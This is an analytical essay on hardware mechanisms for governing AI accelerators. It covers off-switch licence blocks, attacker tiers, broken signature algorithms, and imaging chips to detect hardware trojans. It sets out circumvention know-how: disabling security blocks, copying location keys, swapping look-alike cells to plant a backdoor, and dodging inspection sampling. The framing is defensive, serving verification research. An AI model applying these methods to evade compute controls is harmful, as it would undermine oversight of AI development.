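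Another rule is never to store the same secret in many chips. Suppose it costs $1 million to extract a secret from one chip. If 100,000 chips share that secret, the attack costs $10 per chip. Giving each chip its own secret raises that to $1 million per chip, more than 30 times the price of an H100. If extraction also destroys the chip, the attacker is left with a key to a chip that no longer works.

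Storing no secret at all is better still. A chip that only checks licences can do this by using a public key, but a chip that has to prove something about itself, such as its location, needs a secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes location checks in which a chip signs its replies to distant servers with a private key, and the servers estimate its location from the delay. An owner who copied that key into a second device could move the original chip abroad and leave the second device behind to answer the servers.

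Giving each chip its own private key limits the damage. If copying the key destroyed the original chip, the owner would gain little beyond hiding the loss of one chip from an inspector. If the original survived, the owner would have a working accelerator in a forbidden place. Functions that record or prove how a chip is used therefore need stronger protection for their secrets than functions that only limit its use. Petrie suggests that the security blocks could later produce signed logs of the computations they allow. Each block would then need a secret to sign with, and avoiding such secrets is one of the main advantages of the original design.

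### Petrie's off-switch as a test case

Petrie's main design follows these rules closely. About 36,000 of the roughly 40,000 transistors in each block form the circuit that checks signatures. Even 10,000 blocks take up only about 0.5 percent of the die.

Images of a block would show its public key, which cannot sign licences. They would also show how its random number generator works, but not the numbers it will produce. An old licence would work again only if a block repeated a number. Petrie estimates that with 128-bit numbers, the chance of a match with any of 36 trillion earlier licences is about 1 in 10²⁵. That many licences would cover a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years.

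The images could help an attacker most by showing where each block switches its essential logic on and off. Petrie proposes placing the transistors that perform this check right beside the logic they control, such as an adder or a data switch. Anyone who tried to alter the check would then risk breaking the adder, which would make the chip useless for training a model. Petrie also argues that features on nodes below 7 nm are too small for most common circuit-editing tools. The tools fall short by less than the node names suggest, since some of the finest wires in the Kirin 9030, a 7 nm-class chip, are more than 20 nm wide.

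The number of blocks gives better protection. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and Petrie says an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip. That is at least 5,000 alterations per chip, or 50 million in all. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion, or $20 per alteration.

Accuracy is a bigger problem for such a project than speed. If each alteration took one minute, 100 machines could make 50 million in about a year, so speed alone might not stop it. But if each alteration had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the surrounding logic intact, only one chip in 150 would survive 5,000 of them. At 99.99 percent, 61 percent would survive. Petrie also suggests duplicating parts inside each block, such as the usage counter, so that one alteration is not enough. If that doubled the number of alterations needed,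 the survival rate would fall from 61 percent to 37 percent.

These estimates assume that a single failure ruins the chip, which may be too strict. Chipmakers can sell accelerators with faulty cores switched off, so an attacker might settle for a chip that only partly works. A designer could respond by putting many of the blocks on data paths that every core needs.

Petrie also sketches blocks that do hold secrets, to protect against weaknesses in public-key cryptography. One type uses AES, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key shared with the licensing authority. The maker writes the key into antifuses, tiny elements that change permanently when programmed and keep their contents without power, so the key would still be there when a laboratory took the chip apart. Petrie advises making such secrets unique, so that scanning one block does not unlock many. The authority would also have to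 protect its own copy of every key.

The area of these AES blocks is uncertain. Petrie cites a figure of 20 square micrometres for an AES circuit on a 40 nm process, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Even at the density of SMIC's N+3, that area would hold only about 2,300 transistors, while storing the 128 bits that AES works on would take 4,096 transistors in flip-flops of the kind used to calculate that density.

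Another type of block uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to supply 50 that the block selects at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know up to half of the bits and would typically have to guess about 25 for each new licence. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million, would take roughly a year at one guess a second. Some requests would include more of the known bits and take less time.

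### Attackers with different resources

A design that stops a company from avoiding licence fees may not stop a government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack the hardware, but only selectively. States have specialised laboratories that can fully reverse engineer a chip and alter its circuits.

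Ansari mentions full reverse engineering only in the top tier, but private clients can buy much of that work from teardown firms. A laboratory like SemiAnalysis's would also cost only a small part of the $1 billion that Petrie's main adversary has. Designers should therefore expect attackers in all three tiers to know the layout. The teardown market does not enable attackers in the lower two tiers to alter thousands of working chips.

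Ansari doubts that even states could alter or probe thousands of chips one at a time, calling it "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". The arithmetic for Petrie's design supports this as long as each alteration is slow or risky. But the design loses this protection if an attacker finds a shortcut that needs only one change per chip, or none. Images help attackers most in the search for such shortcuts.

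Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from states. A backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging could affect a whole production run without anyone attacking the chips individually. Petrie's proposed defences include auditing designs and inspecting a sample of finished chips.

Ansari also objects that 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget. Smart cards and payment terminals use considerable area and power to prevent secrets from leaking through power use or radio emissions, and to detect attempts to disrupt a check while it runs. Petrie's main block has no secret to leak, so it has less need for leak protection, but it still needs protection against disruption because a check disrupted at the right moment might accept a forged licence.

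Each block could also use more transistors. If extra protection tripled the size of each block to 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5 percent of the transistors in an H100. The chip could accommodate the added area, though larger blocks could be harder to fit beside time-critical logic. Ansari's objection is more serious for the AES blocks, which need the full set of protections.

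For states, Ansari recommends tamper evidence instead of perfect tamper resistance. The model is nuclear inspection, in which a country that breaks the rules should leave traces that inspectors can find later. This makes sense for a country that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to comply. It does little about a smuggled chip, which no inspector will see again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses a CNAS distinction between attackers who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught and those who don't care who finds out. Tamper evidence mainly deters the first group.

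### Varied designs, short product lives and sealed enclosures

Designers can also reduce the value of what an attacker learns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using a variety of chip designs, so that defeating one leaves the others protected. If a maker sold four versions in equal numbers, what an attacker learned from one would apply to only a quarter of the chips. The versions would have to differ in more than layout. Rearranging the same circuits would force an attacker to find them again in each version, but a mistake in their logic would still affect all four.

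The same work suggests that short product lives help defenders. It assumes that AI accelerators last about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two, and that each generation fixes the weaknesses found in the last. Attackers would then have to start again with each generation. But TechInsights published its process analysis of the B200 within eight months of announcing that it had the chip, so imaging can fit inside a two-year cycle. Understanding and exploiting a security circuit would take additional time. A new generation also doesn't fix the chips already sold, and someone who can't buy new ones legally has good reason to keep using old ones.

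Sensors in the walls of a sealed enclosure could detect an intrusion and erase the keys inside or permanently disable the chip. Ansari discusses a design in which a separate security processor sits inside such an enclosure and controls everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. A single processor would be easier to shield than thousands of scattered blocks, but defeating it would defeat the whole system. The enclosure also has to keep keys secret, whereas Petrie's main blocks hold no secret keys and only have to resist alteration.

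There is little evidence that such enclosures would work for AI accelerators. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Accelerators are hard to enclose because cooling and high-speed data connections have to pass through the enclosure wall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that most research has been on smaller devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

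False alarms could be costly too. If one chip in 10,000 gave a false alarm each day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have ten false alarms a day. If each alarm permanently disabled an H100, the owner would lose about $300,000 of hardware a day.

The claim that nobody could alter thousands of Petrie's blocks without ruining the chip is also untested, since Ansari places hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests trying some protections on user-configurable FPGAs if chip designers won't cooperate. Such a test could find errors in the licensing logic, but it couldn't show how hard it is to alter one transistor beside an adder on a leading-edge die.

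### If the signature algorithm fails

These physical defences would be irrelevant if someone could calculate the private key from the public one, because that person could sign licences for every chip with the same key, without opening any of them. Petrie's main block uses ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, which is secure only as long as that calculation remains too hard to carry out.

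This risk became more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both are nevertheless moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

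The statement did not name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) adds in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the findings weaken those algorithms or break them completely.

Cryptographers have tried to infer more from the US National Security Agency's (NSA) December 2 advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, partly because the NSA asked operators to list their uses of these curves but still allowed a 384-bit curve. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the 384-bit curve. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) later reported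 that the weakness does concern elliptic curves, which would support Valsorda, but the companies' statement did not confirm this.

If Valsorda is right, someone could become able to unlock a chip with Petrie's main block and a 256-bit curve without authorization during the chip's working life. Petrie does not specify a curve, and a larger one would probably need a larger or slower circuit. The maker could not repair chips already sold, because the algorithm and key are hardwired. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to be able to change algorithms, which a hardwired block prevents. Petrie chose hardwiring to reduce the risk of someone tampering with or misconfiguring the key. An updatable key would avoid the repair problem but give attackers an update mechanism to target.

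Switching every block to a single newer algorithm would not remove the risk either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a chip designer who had chosen HAWK a year earlier might already have built it into silicon.

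Petrie's answer, published before any of these discoveries, is to use several algorithms on the same chip, some of them quantum-resistant, along with some blocks that use no cryptography. Adding another type of block does not make a chip easier to unlock, because an attacker still has to satisfy or disable the others. If a quarter of 10,000 blocks used ECDSA and someone broke it, the other 7,500 would still need valid licences. No single algorithm should control most of the blocks, and every core should depend on blocks of several types. Otherwise, breaking one algorithm could free a usable part of every chip.

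## Imaging chips to check that they were built as agreed

The defences in Petrie's design do not work if the factory leaves them out or adds a way to bypass them. Two governments that agreed to fit such circuits to their AI chips would each want to check the other's hardware. Teardown laboratories could do part of this checking by confirming that a chip contains the agreed circuits and nothing extra.

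*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. Petrie also proposes imaging a statistical sample. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives more detail for chips with the separate security processor described earlier, which it calls a "guarantee processor". Under this proposal, testers would check about one in every 1,000 finished devices to see how it behaves and whether it disables itself when someone tampers with it. They would then image some or all of the sampled chips in great detail.

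### From the sample to the comparison

Inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, after production, because a manufacturer that knew which chips a laboratory would examine could build only those as agreed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers, often at short notice. It proposes this for data centres, to find chips that someone altered after delivery. The samples must also reach the laboratory without anyone swapping them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear materials.

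Imaging destroys the samples, so inspectors have to infer the condition of the chips that go into service from the ones they destroyed. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose. One party makes many items, the other picks some to open, and they use the rest if the opened ones are sound. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on processors with protected areas for sensitive computing, says destructive imaging would need a protocol of this type.

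Checking a chip against its design is easier than circuit extraction. The design file gives the type and position of every standard cell, so software only has to decide whether each spot holds the expected cell. An analyst then decides whether each mismatch comes from dust, a poor image or a real change.

### The Bochum experiment

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023, is the main public test of this method. They looked for hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip during its design or manufacture. They had four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, and their design files. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. His colleagues then searched for differences between the chips and the files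 without knowing what or where they were.

Each file had ten changes at random positions. In four places, the file showed a filler cell, which contains no logic, where the chip had a logic cell, so the searchers saw what looked like an addition to the chip. In the other six, the file named the wrong type of logic cell, so the chip's cell looked like a replacement.

The searchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the bottom layer, which contains the cells. Their software lined up the photographs with the file and cut out a picture of each cell. It found additions by looking for vias inside supposed filler cells, and replacements by comparing cells with the same label.

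| Node | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

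The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Debris or dust caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. Steffen Becker, who led part of the work, expects that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

Six replacements per chip are too few to give a reliable detection rate, because finding three of six is compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 88 percent. The chips were also far smaller than AI hardware. The team imaged less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, and imaging an 814 mm² accelerator at the same speed would take three and a half years. An inspectorate would need a 91-beam microscope, which could cut that to about half a day.

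### Results since 2023

The misses at 28 nm could have come from poor images or from cells that really look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out which. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and combined 50 examples of each cell type to filter out noise. Their software raises an alarm when another cell type fits the picture better than the one named in the file.

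This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. At 28 nm, it cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. But at 65 nm, it increased them from six to more than 5,000 because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. The test was also easier than the original, since the results of the first search were already public.

More seriously, the same study found that some cells with different functions had identical via patterns. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small processor core. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version made every check of a program's privileges succeed. They did not manufacture the chip,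 but the design shows that random changes are a poor stand-in for an attack, because an attacker who knows how inspectors work will choose cells they can't tell apart.

The designer can prevent this with little effect on the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in those five pairs from their 28 nm design, its area, timing and power each got worse by less than 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer look like the cell that belonged there. Parties to an agreement could require such a rule for every governed accelerator.

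No comparable test on chips below 28 nm appears to have been published. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike at finer nodes, but they base this on a single 28 nm library. The ion-beam work on 10 nm chips described earlier shows that a laboratory can expose and photograph cells that small, but not how many planted changes it would find. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* covers designs for a 7 nm process that had not yet gone to a factory. Four teams of designers tried to leave no room for trojans, but even their best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses, so carefully designed chips also need to be inspected after they are made.

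Checking the false alarms from a large chip could take a lot of work. Suppose half of an H100's 80 billion transistors are in standard cells with eight transistors each, for a total of 5 billion cells. At the improved 28 nm rate of 62 false alarms per million cells, one chip would produce about 310,000 false alarms. A full-time analyst checking one a minute would need more than two and a half years to get through them.

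Imaging a second chip would help if the factory had made the same change to every chip. Dust rarely lands in the same place twice, so the inspectors could ignore any mismatch that appeared on only one chip. If false alarms were completely random, only about 20 would appear on both chips. In practice there would be more, because software that misreads one type of cell will misread it on every chip.

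### How many chips to sample

Suppose a factory alters a share p of its chips, and the laboratory recognises every altered chip it images. The chance that n random samples include at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the factory alters a fraction p of its chips, the chance that all n samples are clean is (1 − p)^n. If it alters 10 percent, 29 samples give inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047. If it alters 1 percent, they need 299 samples for the same chance. These sample sizes hardly depend on how many chips the factory makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

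Laboratories also miss some altered chips. If a laboratory recognises one with probability r, each sample exposes the cheating with probability p × r, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p × r)^n. The table shows how many samples give a 95 percent chance of detection.

| Share of chips altered | Every altered sample recognised | Half recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
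| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

At $30,000 each, 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million. A 91-beam microscope would take about five months to image one layer of each. Governments could afford this, but looking for changes made to only one chip in a thousand would cost ten times as much.

Aarne and Petrie instead fix the share of devices to test. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, the chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered devices is 63 percent. For 10,000 altered devices, the scale of misuse that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent, the chance is above 99.99 percent. But if the inspectors saved money by imaging only a tenth of the tested devices, the chance of imaging an altered one would be about 10 percent for 1,000 altered devices and 63 percent for 10,000. The other tests might miss altered devices that aren't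 imaged, because a trojan can stay inactive until it receives a rare signal.

If every chip has been changed, any sample will contain the change, but the laboratory still has to recognise it. In the table, each sample counts as a new chance to recognise it, which is reasonable when dust or a bad image causes the misses. If the factory has swapped two cells that look identical, r is zero for every sample, and imaging a thousand chips is no better than imaging one. The inspectors would do better to spend their money on a few excellent sets of images.

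Chip size affects which kind of cheating is practical. A mask for an accelerator as large as the H100 has room for only one die, so a change to the mask affects every chip printed with it. To alter only some chips this way, the factory would need a second mask, which overseers there could look for. A mask for a small guarantee processor might hold 40 copies of the die. If the factory altered one copy, 2.5 percent of the chips would carry the change, and the inspectors would need 119 samples.

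Petrie's design also helps inspectors, because an attacker has to disable most of the thousands of security blocks on each chip. If the factory had visibly altered half of them, inspectors who imaged five random blocks on one chip would capture at least one altered block 97 percent of the time. They would still have to examine more than the blocks, because there could be a bypass elsewhere on the die.

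### What a matching image leaves out

The Bochum photographs show the layer that contains the cells but not the wiring above it, so they could not reveal a rerouted wire. X-rays could help. Levi and Aeppli planted a small flaw in the design file for the lowest wiring layer of their 16 nm chip, and it was obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image. One flaw does not establish a detection rate, and scanning a whole die at that resolution would take far too long. Laboratory X-ray machines are even slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* describes a scan that took just over ten hours to cover about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, roughly a cube 11 micrometres wide.

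A factory can also change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape, by altering the doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls such changes extremely difficult to detect in practice, especially in large, advanced chips. Microscopes have become much faster since then, and some imaging methods can show doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect those methods to be costly and difficult to apply evenly across a whole die.

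A perfect match between the chip and the design file proves only that the factory followed the file. The Bochum team assumed that the original design was trustworthy, but rival governments could not assume that. Aarne and Petrie suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, or a new design that both sides develop together. If trust is too low for that, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave matching outputs. A backdoor in one processor would then work only if the other had a matching one.

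Inspection also exposes trade secrets, since an inspector with the images and the full design file would know more about the chip than any teardown customer. But inspectors do not need the full file to compare the images with the design. The Bochum team published only reduced, anonymised versions of its design files, and Dorschel and colleagues could still use them because their software learned what each type of cell looks like from the photographs. The manufacturer could therefore withhold the internal layout of its cells, though inspectors would still learn where each cell sits. Putting the governance functions on a separate chip with an open design would protect more of the manufacturer's secrets, because inspectors could examine that chip closely without seeing the accelerator's circuits.

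### Who could do the inspecting

Existing teardown firms have much of the equipment and staff needed for these checks, but few would be acceptable to both the United States and China. TechInsights is a Canadian firm with private equity owners and undisclosed government clients, and China has blacklisted it. SemiAnalysis's laboratory is in Oregon and Cellixsoft is in Beijing, so each would raise similar doubts in the other country. These firms also sell analysis to chipmakers' competitors, so a manufacturer would hesitate to give them a confidential design file.

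The two sides do not have to agree on one laboratory. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, several member states, or both test the chips, with chips assigned to facilities at random. Each government could build its own laboratory if it had to, as SemiAnalysis did, or a third country could host a shared one. For example, the Paul Scherrer Institute, a large public research institute in Switzerland, already images chips with X-rays, although it would need other equipment to inspect whole accelerators.

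A laboratory that favoured one side could hide a real difference or invent one. If it claimed that the factory had altered every chip, the other side could check the same spot on another sample. A claim about a single chip is harder to settle, so the laboratory would have to preserve the die for a second examination. Imaging from the back makes this possible because it leaves the layer of cells in place.

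Governments would also need to know how good each laboratory is, and the Bochum experiment offers a cheap way to test this. An examiner can plant changes in a copy of the design file, give it to the laboratory with an ordinary chip and count how many changes the laboratory finds. If it finds all of 29 planted changes, the examiner can be 95 percent confident that it recognises at least 90 percent of changes of that kind. The examiner would have to choose the changes as an expert attacker would, because a laboratory that finds every random swap may still miss an inverter in place of a buffer.
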